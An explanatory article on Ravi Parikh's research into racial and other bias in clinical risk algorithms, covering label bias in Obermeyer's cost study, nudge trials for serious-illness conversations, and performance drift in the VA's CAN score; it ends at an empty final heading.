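# Ravi B. Parikh on bias in health-care AI and how to address it

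## What did Parikh and his co-authors say makes medical AI biased?

Hospitals and insurers use algorithms to estimate which patients will fall ill, need costly care or die, and doctors act on these estimates. Ravi B. Parikh, an oncologist and health-policy researcher, builds such algorithms and studies which patients they serve badly. He is an associate professor at Emory University's medical school and, according to Winship Cancer Institute's profile *Ravi B. Parikh, MD, MPP, FACP*, directs the Human-Algorithm Collaboration Lab, which tests algorithms in the care of people with cancer and other serious illnesses. He also has a financial interest in the field. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024), a review he wrote with Coots, Linn and colleagues, he disclosed fees and equity from GNS Healthcare, Thyme Care and Onc.AI, fees from others including ConcertAI,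 Mendel.ai and the insurer Humana, and research grants from Humana and Mendel.ai.

In 2019 Parikh and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, Stephanie Teeple and Amol Navathe, wrote a two-page opinion article, or Viewpoint, for the December issue of the medical journal JAMA. Parikh, Teeple and Navathe (2019), in *Addressing Bias in Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argued that AI can unintentionally spread bias through medicine, and that careful use of AI can also counteract bias. Levins (2019), in *Recognizing and Addressing Bias in Health Care AI/Algorithms*, summarized the article for Penn and quoted its conclusion that AI, because it relies on historical data and some of those data came from biased practices, "can create or perpetuate biases that may worsen patient outcomes". Developers can reduce the harm by choosing their data carefully and considering where they deploy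 the AI. The article came out soon after a much-publicized study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of their needs, but Levins stressed that racial bias is only one of many ways AI can go wrong.

In *Bias and Disparities in Clinical AI*, a slide lecture from 2022 or later, Parikh divided the causes of bias into two types and credited the division to the JAMA article. Statistical bias is a gap between an algorithm's result and the true value. Social bias is inequity in the delivery of care. Clinicians' decisions bring that inequity into the records, and an algorithm then learns it. He illustrated both types with published studies, some of which had narrower findings than a slide has room to explain.

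### From old records to a decision

*Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) shows how a clinical risk algorithm works. The researchers wanted to identify patients whose doctors should talk with them soon about their goals and end-of-life wishes. Their training data, the past records from which an algorithm learns, were the ages, diagnoses and laboratory results of 18,567 patients at Penn's cancer clinics. They chose death within 180 days of a clinic visit as the label, the outcome that the algorithm is to predict. From up to 559 variables per patient, the software identified combinations associated with death and produced a formula that gives any new patient a score between 0 and 100%. The researchers tested the formula on 7,958 patients whose records were not used in training.

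Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a patient gets attention, and the Penn team chose 30%. For four weeks in October 2018, they gave 15 clinicians printed lists of the patients an earlier version of the algorithm had flagged at that threshold. The clinicians judged 100 of the 171 patients they assessed to be suitable for the conversation.

An algorithm can be right on average at every level of risk and still fail to flag most of the people who die. Calibration measures how closely predicted risk matches observed risk, while the false-negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the algorithm failed to flag. Suppose an algorithm gives 900 patients a 10% risk of death and another 100 patients a 40% risk. If 90 of the 900 and 40 of the 100 die, the algorithm is perfectly calibrated. But with a threshold of 30%, it flags only the second group, so it misses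 90 of the 130 patients who die, a false-negative rate of 69%.

Real scores are seldom perfectly calibrated. Parikh, Manz and colleagues compared three formulas. One, of the same type as the formula behind the printed lists, systematically underestimated the risk of death. Another generally overestimated it for patients whose predicted risk was above 30%.

### Statistical bias

Parikh said statistical bias can come from poor sampling, badly chosen labels, effects that differ between groups, and measurement error in predictors (the facts about a patient that go into the score).

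Sampling causes bias when a group supplies few of the records. Software that fits a formula to 9,000 White patients and 1,000 Black patients reduces its total error mostly by fitting the White patients. The formula then describes the majority well but works poorly for minority patients whose illness follows a different pattern. In a later interview for Emory University's *Dr. Ravi Parikh Advances Ethical AI in Healthcare*, Parikh said his ethical concerns included the groups that training datasets often overlook.

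Sampling also causes bias when the members of a group who appear in the records are not typical of that group. Coots and colleagues describe a heart-failure score whose training data showed fewer hospital deaths among Black patients than expected. Patients who had already seen one of a hospital's cardiologists were more likely to be admitted to its cardiology service, and fewer Black patients had seen one, so the Black patients admitted may have been those with the best access to care. The algorithm learns from such data that Black patients are at lower risk. It might then underestimate the risk to Black patients who are much sicker than those in the training data, at a hospital that serves mainly poor and uninsured people.

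Parikh's example of under-sampling is the Framingham Risk Score, a long-established calculator of heart risk. According to his slide, the score predicts nearly 20% lower risk for African Americans than for White people with similar clinical characteristics. The slide cites Gijsberts, Groenewegen and colleagues (2015), *Race/Ethnic Differences in the Associations of the Framingham Risk Factors*. Gijsberts and colleagues support the premise that researchers developed the score in a largely White population, but they do not report a 20% gap in predicted risk. They pooled 60,211 people from 15 cohorts, 46,788 of them White and 7,200 Black, and measured how strongly each Framingham risk factor was associated with a first heart attack or stroke. Ten more years of age multiplied the hazard, roughly the rate of such events, by 1.89 in White participants and by 1.52 in Black participants. The second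 figure is 80% of the first, which probably explains the slide's number. Cholesterol had a stronger association in Black participants, with each extra unit multiplying the hazard by 1.20, compared with 1.09 in White participants.

These results fit better under another of Parikh's headings, heterogeneity of effects, which means that the same fact about a patient predicts different things in different groups. A formula with a single weight for age will set it close to the value that fits the majority. For Black patients, weights derived from White patients give too much weight to age and too little to cholesterol, so the score may be too high or too low. Other things equal, it is most likely to underestimate the risk for a younger Black patient with high cholesterol. Under this heading, Parikh cited a 2021 conference paper of his own that found significantly higher false-negative rates for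 African Americans than for White patients. Differing effects could produce such a gap, but so could a difference in how each group's risk is spread around the threshold.

How badly Framingham serves Black patients is less settled than the slide suggests. Gijsberts and colleagues mention British research on Framingham and a second score, QRISK2. Of the African Caribbean participants who later had a cardiovascular event, the scores had rated only 10% to 24% as high-risk. That is a false-negative rate of at least 76%, but the paper gives no matching figure for White participants, so it shows that the scores are weak, not necessarily that they are biased. Coots and colleagues, including Parikh, write that Framingham predicted coronary heart disease "reasonably well" in Black people. They object to the label, the outcome the score was trained to predict, because it covers only coronary disease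 and Black people have higher rates of heart failure. A doctor who uses the score as a general measure of heart risk will therefore underestimate Black patients' risk.

This is label bias, which occurs when the label measures the thing of interest less accurately for one group than for another. Parikh's slide on this cites Obermeyer's cost study. Coots and colleagues work through a simpler example, diabetes. A developer might label people as diabetic only if they report a doctor's diagnosis, or might also use a blood test to find undiagnosed cases. With the first label, the algorithm learns to predict diagnosis instead of disease. It gives low scores to groups that seldom see a doctor, so their undiagnosed members miss the screening that would have detected their diabetes.

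Measurement error in predictors affects the facts that go into the formula. Parikh opened his lecture with an example. Two White men aged 60, both non-smokers, come to a clinic with identical cholesterol readings and the same blood pressure of 150/85. A calculator not named on the slide puts the first man's ten-year risk at 9.3%, and he gets a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. It puts the second man's at 4.2%, and he gets none. The first man has a nine-to-five job with days off for appointments. His doctor caught his pre-diabetes early and started him on blood-pressure medicine, which he takes regularly. The second man works in construction and cannot take time off to see a doctor. He has undiagnosed diabetes and no prescription for his blood pressure.

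The Framingham calculator could rank these two men in the wrong order because its inputs include diabetes and the use of blood-pressure drugs, and a man with no diagnosis and no prescription gets no points for either. Both inputs were associated with higher risk among White participants in the pooled data of Gijsberts and colleagues. Diabetes had a hazard ratio of 1.95 in that group. Applying that ratio as a rough correction would raise the second man's score from 4.2% to about 8%, most of the way to the first man's.

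If the training data contain many such men, the error also affects other patients. The "healthy" comparison group then includes people with undiagnosed diabetes, so the difference between the groups shrinks and the algorithm learns to give diabetes too little weight. An audit by race would not detect the error, because both of Parikh's men are White and the error is tied to their jobs and their access to a doctor.

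### Social bias

With social bias, an algorithm can do harm even when it reproduces the records accurately, because the records describe unequal care. Parikh's example was testing for BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, inherited variants that predispose people to cancer. *Health Care Segregation, Physician Recommendation, and Racial Disparities in BRCA1/2 Testing* (McCarthy and colleagues, 2016) covered 3,016 women in Pennsylvania and Florida who were diagnosed with breast cancer between 2007 and 2009. The ASCO Post reported that 26.7% of the Black women and 47.5% of the White women had the test. The odds of testing (the share tested divided by the share not tested) were therefore about 0.36 for Black women and 0.90 for White women. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio on Parikh's slide, 0.40.

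A difference in need might explain some of this, if Black patients were less likely to carry a mutation. The odds ratio rose to 0.66 after McCarthy and colleagues adjusted for mutation risk, clinical factors, sociodemographic characteristics and attitudes about testing. The slide attributes that rise to mutation risk alone, but they adjusted for all these factors at once, so the figure does not isolate the effect of mutation risk. When they also adjusted for whether a doctor had recommended the test, the ratio reached 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 1.02, which just includes 1, or no difference. They concluded that doctors' recommendations largely explain the racial gap that remained. The women reported these recommendations themselves, and their reports may be imperfect.

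Suppose a developer trains an algorithm on those records to suggest who should have the test, using past testing as the label. The algorithm would learn that doctors test Black women less, and would suggest the test less often for a Black woman than for a White woman with the same mutation risk. If a Black woman who carries a mutation goes untested as a result, she loses the chance to act on it. According to Sorscher (2025), in *Health Care Equity and BRCA1/2 Testing*, guidelines recommend surgery to prevent ovarian cancer and regular breast MRI scans for carriers, and the same measures for relatives who carry the variant. The algorithm would accurately predict what doctors do, and more records from the same clinics would not correct the disparity. McCarthy and colleagues did not build such an algorithm. Parikh inferred, reasonably, that unequal testing would lead to unequal software.

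The testing gap has also varied with time and place. *BRCA1/2 testing among young women with breast cancer in Massachusetts, 2010–2013* reports that Black women aged 45 and under were still less likely than White women to get the recommended test. It also cites a large study from California and Georgia that found no racial difference in 2013–2014 across all ages combined. An algorithm trained on the 2007–2009 records could reproduce a disparity in places where doctors had since narrowed it.

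Parikh's other illustration concerns laboratory tests. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to examine whether the existence of a test order, whatever the result, predicted who would be alive three years later. Parikh's slide says as a general rule that it does, but the study found this for 233 of 272 tests. An order was associated with lower survival for 211 of them and with higher survival for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests from routine checkups. The hour of the test also mattered, because doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who look well. Among patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm.

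Agniel and colleagues showed that medical records reflect doctors' concern as well as patients' health, though they did not compare racial groups. The risk of bias depends on how evenly doctors distribute that concern. If they order fewer tests for one group than for another that is equally sick, the missing orders will lower the first group's risk scores. Parikh's own mortality algorithm used such signals, including the number of results for each laboratory test and the proportion that doctors had ordered as urgent.

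Parikh traced both kinds of bias to one "fundamental problem", a biased process of generating data, and in practice they overlap. The construction worker's missing diagnosis is a measurement error, but he lacks the diagnosis because his job keeps him away from the doctor. A year before the JAMA article, Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data*, grouped the problems under missing data, small samples, and misclassification or measurement error. They put clinicians' implicit bias in the last group and did not separate the two kinds as Parikh did. Parikh's division is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix. A blood test would correct the construction worker's score, but more tests on patients would not change a record of whom doctors chose to refer.

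Records that preserve doctors' habits can also be used to examine them, and the hopeful half of the JAMA article draws on this. Levins relates the authors' example of software that flags a questionable opioid prescription at the end of a primary-care clinician's day, while there is still time to reconsider it.

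## What did Obermeyer's 2019 study find, and how does Parikh's work relate to it?

The cost study on Parikh's slide is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published in Science on October 25, 2019. It examines an algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems try to reserve them for the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper does not name the algorithm or its developer. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment on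 the results.

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but Obermeyer and his co-authors had the inputs, the label and the scores for primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the same patients' later health and costs. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The claims data covered age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

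### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Overall, Black patients had a slightly higher average percentile than White patients (52 against 50), but the gap was too small to reflect how much sicker they were, with an average of 1.9 conditions against 1.2.

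Undiagnosed illness could distort these counts, but physical measurements showed the same pattern. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these gaps imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

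Obermeyer and his colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many places in the program Black patients had lost because of the bias. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working algorithm could reproduce those swaps exactly, because they depend on how ill each patient turned out to be in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

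### Why accurate cost predictions can misjudge need

The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups, so anyone who checked the algorithm only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found no problem. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

In an invented example, Carol and Joan each have four chronic conditions of equal severity. Carol lives near a clinic and can take time off work, so each condition leads to $3,000 of care a year. Joan misses appointments because she cannot leave her job, so each of her conditions leads to only $2,000. Using their past bills, an algorithm correctly predicts costs of $12,000 for Carol and $8,000 for Joan. If the program accepts patients with predicted costs of $12,000 or more, Carol gets a nurse and Joan does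 not. Someone with Joan's access to care would need six conditions to qualify. Patients with poor access are therefore sicker than other patients with the same score, even though every cost prediction is correct.

The hospital's data had the same pattern. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Insurance could not explain the gap, since all the patients were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested other barriers, such as transport, child care and inflexible jobs, as well as problems in how doctors and Black patients deal with each other. They cited a randomized trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when assigned to a Black doctor than to a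 White one. Their own data could not separate these causes.

Doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.83). Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

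### What happened with other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms of their own on the same patients, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted "avoidable" cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They tested each algorithm on patients whose records they had held back from training, and looked at the group at or above the 97th percentile.

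| Label | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the algorithm's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the program partly to save money. The researchers accepted that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for the manufacturer. But they argued that avoidable cost or illness is a better target, because these programs don't reduce costs overall and mainly prevent the crises that put people in the hospital. None of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit from the program. Health systems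 assume that the neediest patients benefit most, and the study relied on the same assumption.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the two teams replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This is the strongest evidence that the fix works beyond one hospital, though the test measured how the scores would change, not what happened to patients. The paper described a plan to build the fix into a later version of the product. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the study on the KFF podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

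### How the study relates to Parikh's work

In February 2019, eight months before the cost study appeared, Parikh, Obermeyer and Navathe argued in *Regulation of predictive analytics in medicine*, a policy article in Science, that algorithms must meet regulatory standards of clinical benefit.

The JAMA Viewpoint by Parikh, Teeple and Navathe appeared about a month after Obermeyer's study. It classified types of bias and presented no new data. When Levins announced it on November 25, he mentioned recent headlines about racial bias in widely used algorithms, but that remark was his own and does not show that the Viewpoint was a response to Obermeyer.

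Parikh later cited the study twice in his lecture, first to show that health care is "not immune" to biased AI and then as his example of "picking bad outcomes". He listed badly chosen labels under statistical bias. The algorithm predicted cost accurately, so it fits that category only if it should have estimated patients' need instead. Cost misrepresented need because care was unequal, so the case also belongs under social bias.

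In their review, Coots and colleagues, including Parikh, concluded from the study that label bias is fixable and preventable, "at least in some circumstances", if developers choose their prediction targets thoughtfully. The qualification matters because the manufacturer's repair of its algorithm depended on claims data that already included a reasonable measure of illness.

### How far a better label goes

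Suppose the program now ranks patients by their number of chronic conditions. Carol and Joan each have four, so they should rank equally. But Joan seldom sees a doctor, and if nobody has tested her kidneys, her record may list only three. She would then still rank below Carol, though her score would be a quarter lower instead of a third.

Other labels have similar problems. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that a recorded diagnosis depends partly on the clinician's judgment and on what the clinic can afford. Measurements can also be biased. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have given systematically biased readings across racial groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes some measurement bias as inevitable and says it is most harmful when it skews the label against a vulnerable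 group. A new label will therefore also have some error, and a developer who switches to it needs some evidence that the error is smaller.

There is such evidence for the cost algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish their patients' records, so they released artificial ones with similar statistical patterns. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records to compare two formulas that differed only in their label, which was either cost or health. Both formulas underestimated Black patients' chronic conditions more than White patients'. Training on health instead of cost shrank that gap by 0.47 conditions per patient, to 0.13 (with an interval of 0.01 to 0.25). The formula trained on cost also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a bias that an audit by race would have missed. The formula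 trained on health showed no detectable difference between the sexes.

Modenesi and colleagues also converted the commercial score into a prediction of illness to find where it was wrong. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions compared with 1.36 observed. But it was too low by 0.78 conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and too high for healthier groups. About half of the Black patients' records fell into the first group, compared with a third of the White patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because the score underestimated illness in very sick people of both races, and a larger share of Black patients were very sick. The rest was a gap between Black and White patients within the same group. Changing the label reduced both errors. However, an audit compares predictions with a recorded outcome, so it generally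 cannot detect bias in that outcome. This one could because the data included a better measure of illness than cost.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the related criticism that cost would have passed the usual validity checks, because it is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use. Those checks would have missed the mistake of treating use as need.

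### Finding a biased label early

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) proposed AEquity, a test that needs only a small sample and could help developers find a bad label before building a product. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, then used its errors to estimate how many records it would need to learn each group's pattern. If this number differs greatly between Black and White patients with the same label, the label may apply to different kinds of people in each group.

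They tested it on Obermeyer's three labels with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. Among patients classified as high-risk by total cost, the racial difference was 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to needing about 39% more records for one group than for the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among low-risk patients, there were differences with all three labels, but they were smallest with chronic conditions.

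AEquity recovered an answer that Obermeyer had already published, which is a fair but easy first test. It ranks the labels a developer has thought of but cannot identify a better one. A difference between groups also does not prove that a label is biased, because two groups can have different illnesses for reasons unrelated to measurement. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot pinpoint the cause of a bias. They did not test for label bias in chest X-rays because they lacked a more trustworthy set of diagnoses for comparison.

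### When cost is the only label available

When developers are stuck with a biased label, adding more information about each patient can make matters worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) proved in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. An algorithm given only the number of conditions Carol and Joan have would predict the same cost for both, say $10,000, and correctly rank them as equally needy. Adding their past bills would make the cost predictions more accurate, but the algorithm would then wrongly rank one as needier than the other.

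Their general condition is that a developer predicting cost linearly from an extra fact should leave it out if, among patients who are alike on all the other inputs, the fact goes with higher cost but lower need, or the reverse. When the label differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice holds and more information does no harm on average.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on Obermeyer's artificial records. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past spending, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every program size, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients. The researchers removed spending and demographic inputs together,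 so the result does not show which of them made the larger model perform worse.

This is hard to apply because developers lack data on patients' true need. They can easily check whether an input is associated with higher cost, but not with greater need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring true need in a smaller group of patients, too few to train a model but enough to test which inputs to drop.

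## What remedies did Parikh propose, and which have been tried?

Changing the label greatly reduced the bias in the cost algorithm, but Parikh has also proposed remedies for other kinds of bias. Levins wrote that Parikh and colleagues, in their JAMA article, suggested using less biased source data and using AI to catch doctors' biased decisions as they make them. A slide in Parikh's later lecture lists both, along with software that detects bias in doctors' notes, continuous tracking of an algorithm's outputs, and simulated datasets to "pressure-test" for bias. Levins did not list every method in the article, so the last three may be older than the slide.

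### Less biased data

The slide speaks of "(relatively) unbiased" sources and gives two examples, data from before a clinician's decision and continuously recorded data.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which emergency patients will get worse. A nurse measures every patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure on arrival, and a doctor later orders blood tests for the patients who worry her. An algorithm that uses only the nurse's measurements cannot learn which patients doctors worry about, so it cannot copy a habit of worrying less about one group. However, Agniel and colleagues found that test orders help predict survival, so an algorithm without them may be less accurate and miss more of the very sick patients in every group.

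Continuous recording works similarly. A bedside monitor takes a reading every minute whether or not anyone is concerned, so the existence of a reading is not evidence of a doctor's opinion. But someone still decides which patients to connect, and the sensor may be less accurate for some groups, as pulse oximeters are.

Neither kind of data covers people who don't seek care. The construction worker in Parikh's lecture would have no readings until he was ill enough to come in. Better inputs also don't fix a bad label, since an algorithm built to predict cost will do so even if its vital-sign data are flawless.

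### Software that checks doctors

The JAMA article illustrated checks on doctors with the example of an opioid prescription written at the end of a clinic day. Software could compare each prescription with what the same doctor gave similar patients earlier. For example, a doctor might prescribe opioids to 5 of every 100 patients with back pain in the morning, but to 8 of every 100 after 4 pm. If the patients are alike, fatigue or hurry probably explains the extra three prescriptions, but the software cannot identify which three they are. If it flags all eight, five of the alerts will be for prescriptions the doctor would have written anyway, and if she cancels all eight, those five patients will lose a drug she would normally have given them.

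The comparison also treats past practice as correct. If doctors have long undertreated pain in one group, an adequate prescription for someone in that group will look unusual, and the software may flag it. Neither Levins nor Parikh's slides report a test of such a system.

Software that looks for bias in doctors' notes might count how often doctors call patients "non-compliant" and compare groups who missed the same number of appointments. A clinic could raise the pattern with its doctors, and a developer could keep the word out of the training data. A related problem is that someone first has to decide which phrases are biased, and those judgments become the label for the detection software. "Non-compliant" may accurately describe a patient who stopped taking his pills but leave out that he couldn't afford them. The slides report no test of this idea either.

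### A trial of prompts to doctors

Parikh's best evidence that an algorithm can help disadvantaged patients comes from a randomized trial at Penn. The algorithm prompted doctors to have a conversation they often put off, rather than to reconsider decisions they had already made.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, wanted more patients with cancer to have a serious-illness conversation, a structured talk about their prognosis and what they want from treatment. Most patients with cancer die without a documented one, partly because oncologists fail to recognize more than half of the patients who will die in the next 6 to 12 months.

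The trial ran from June to November 2019 in nine clinics, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. For the first four weeks, no clinic received the prompts. Every four weeks after that, the researchers introduced the prompts to two more groups of clinics, in random order. In this "stepped-wedge" design, every clinic eventually gets the prompts, and those still waiting serve as a comparison group.

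Each Thursday, clinicians received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'. It linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk of death within 180 days, leaving out anyone below 10%. On the morning of each appointment, clinicians who had not opted out received a text message reminding them to consider the conversation.

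Conversations with high-risk patients rose from 3.6% of visits to 15.2%. After adjustment for differences between clinics and periods, the increase was 11.6 percentage points. Parikh's slide divides the visits by patients' race and ethnicity:

| High-risk patients | Without prompts | With prompts | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 3.9% (58 of 1,494) | 14.2% (201 of 1,417) | 10.3 |
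| Non-Hispanic Black | 3.6% (17 of 467) | 16.9% (69 of 408) | 13.3 |
| Other | 1.2% (2 of 164) | 19.5% (34 of 174) | 18.3 |

The last row of the slide has 408 where it should have 174. The trial had 1,999 high-risk visits with prompts, which leaves 174 for this group, and 34 of 174 is 19.5%, the rate on the slide. With 408, the rate would be 8.3%.

Black patients clearly shared in the increase, but the figures are weak evidence that AI narrowed a racial gap, because Black and White patients started only 0.3 points apart. According to the slide, the effect was significantly larger for "non-White minorities". A simple calculation from the slide's counts gives an extra rise of 3.0 points for Black patients (95% interval −1.5 to 7.5), which chance could explain, and 4.4 points for all non-White patients together (95% interval 0.4 to 8.3). The interval for all non-White patients would probably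 be wider if the calculation allowed for patients who share a doctor.

The longer follow-up did not confirm a racial difference. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported 40 weeks of results for 20,506 patients. They tested whether the effect varied by age, race and ethnicity, sex, insurance or type of clinic, and found a significant difference only for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Conversations rose from 0.9% to 5.2% of visits for Medicaid patients, compared with 1.3% to 4.4% for all patients. The Medicaid result is a better example of a narrowed gap, but the evidence is modest (P = 0.03). With five independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in seven.

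These subgroup figures concern conversations, not health outcomes. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Hospice enrollment, intensive care and hospital deaths did not change detectably. Manz and colleagues did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, and they reported the end-of-life results by predicted risk, not by race.

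It is also unclear how much the algorithm contributed. Conversations rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits among patients it had not flagged, so the emails or a general change of habit must also have had an effect. A later randomized trial, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, had weaker results. Within six months, 11.5% of patients had a conversation when only clinicians received prompts, compared with 11.2% in an active control group. Prompting both clinicians and patients raised the figure to 14.1%, a difference that barely reached statistical significance.

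### Tracking an algorithm after launch

Parikh's proposal to track outputs continuously addresses performance drift, a shift in an algorithm's accuracy after deployment as patients, care or records change. He and his colleagues studied drift in the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses to predict hospitalization and death among more than 5 million veterans in primary care. VA staff use the score to decide which veterans get extra help and to plan services.

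In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a version of the score trained on records from 2016. They compared veterans' scores each December with their outcomes over the next 90 days, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans between 2016 and 2021.

At the 90th percentile, a threshold that several VA programs use, 18.3% of flagged veterans were hospitalized or died in the first year of the study, compared with 14.3% in the last year. Among veterans who had neither outcome, the share wrongly flagged rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Kolla and colleagues estimated that this increase added 18,288 false positives to the roughly 450,000 that the score would have produced anyway.

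Much of this drift came from a change in the veterans' outcomes, not from a worse ranking of their risks. Because the threshold was a percentile, the score flagged about 100 of every 1,000 veterans in both the first year and the last, while the number who were hospitalized or died fell from 38 to 30. The flagged group included 18 of the 38 in the first year and 14 of the 30 in the last, a little under half each time. The same number of flags therefore included more false positives.

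Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, veterans had fewer hospital admissions and more telehealth appointments. Some of the "false positives" may therefore have been sick people who stayed out of the hospital.

The drift also affected a measure of the VA's performance, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. This share barely moved between 2018 and 2020, from 2.9% to 2.8%, but false positives rose from 61% to 69% of the high-risk veterans who had a visit. Anyone tracking only the visit rate would have missed this change. In an interview for HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, Parikh said this could mislead policymakers about the quality of care, though he noted that palliative care can also help people who are not close to death.

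The study is good evidence for monitoring, but it does not show whether the drift was worse for any racial group. Its main results combine all veterans, of whom 18.8% were Black and 75.1% were White in the final year. An overall figure can stay steady while errors rise in one group and fall in another, so to detect bias, a hospital has to calculate the same figures for each group.

The researchers also found the drift by looking back. They published their results in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes they measured. Parikh complained in the interview that hospitals too often correct algorithms only after retrospective studies like this one, and he recommended several ways to act sooner:

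- A governance committee should continuously review each algorithm's performance and its effects on patients.
- Staff should track the inputs as well as the predictions. A jump in missing laboratory results or telehealth visits can give early warning of drift.
- The hospital should decide in advance when and how it will recalibrate an algorithm or suspend it.
- Clinicians should hear when events such as a pandemic make a score less reliable, and managers should pause any quality measure that depends on it.

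Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining on new data for large, lasting ones. Recalibration adjusts the scores but not the underlying formula. They acknowledge that it may not suit the CAN score, because common methods leave patients in the same order of risk, so the same veterans would remain in the top tenth. The VA could also use a flexible threshold, flagging 8% of veterans instead of 10% when hospitalizations fall. This would reduce false alarms but miss more of the people who become seriously ill.

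### Testing on simulated patients

Parikh also told the interviewer that hospitals should stress-test algorithms under different conditions, which is close to the slide's idea of simulated datasets. Unlike with real records, the developer of a simulated dataset decides how ill each patient is and can compare the algorithm's score with the truth. To test for the construction worker's problem, a developer could create 1,000 patients with diabetes, copy them, and delete the diagnosis from the copies. Any difference between the two sets of scores would show how much the algorithm penalizes people with undiagnosed diabetes.

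Such a test covers only the problems its designer thinks of. It shows what happens if a diagnosis is missing, but not how often diagnoses are missing or for whom. A developer who generates artificial patients from real records may also reproduce the bias in those records, as Obermeyer's team did on purpose. Parikh's slide includes no results from simulated data.

### Who should do the work

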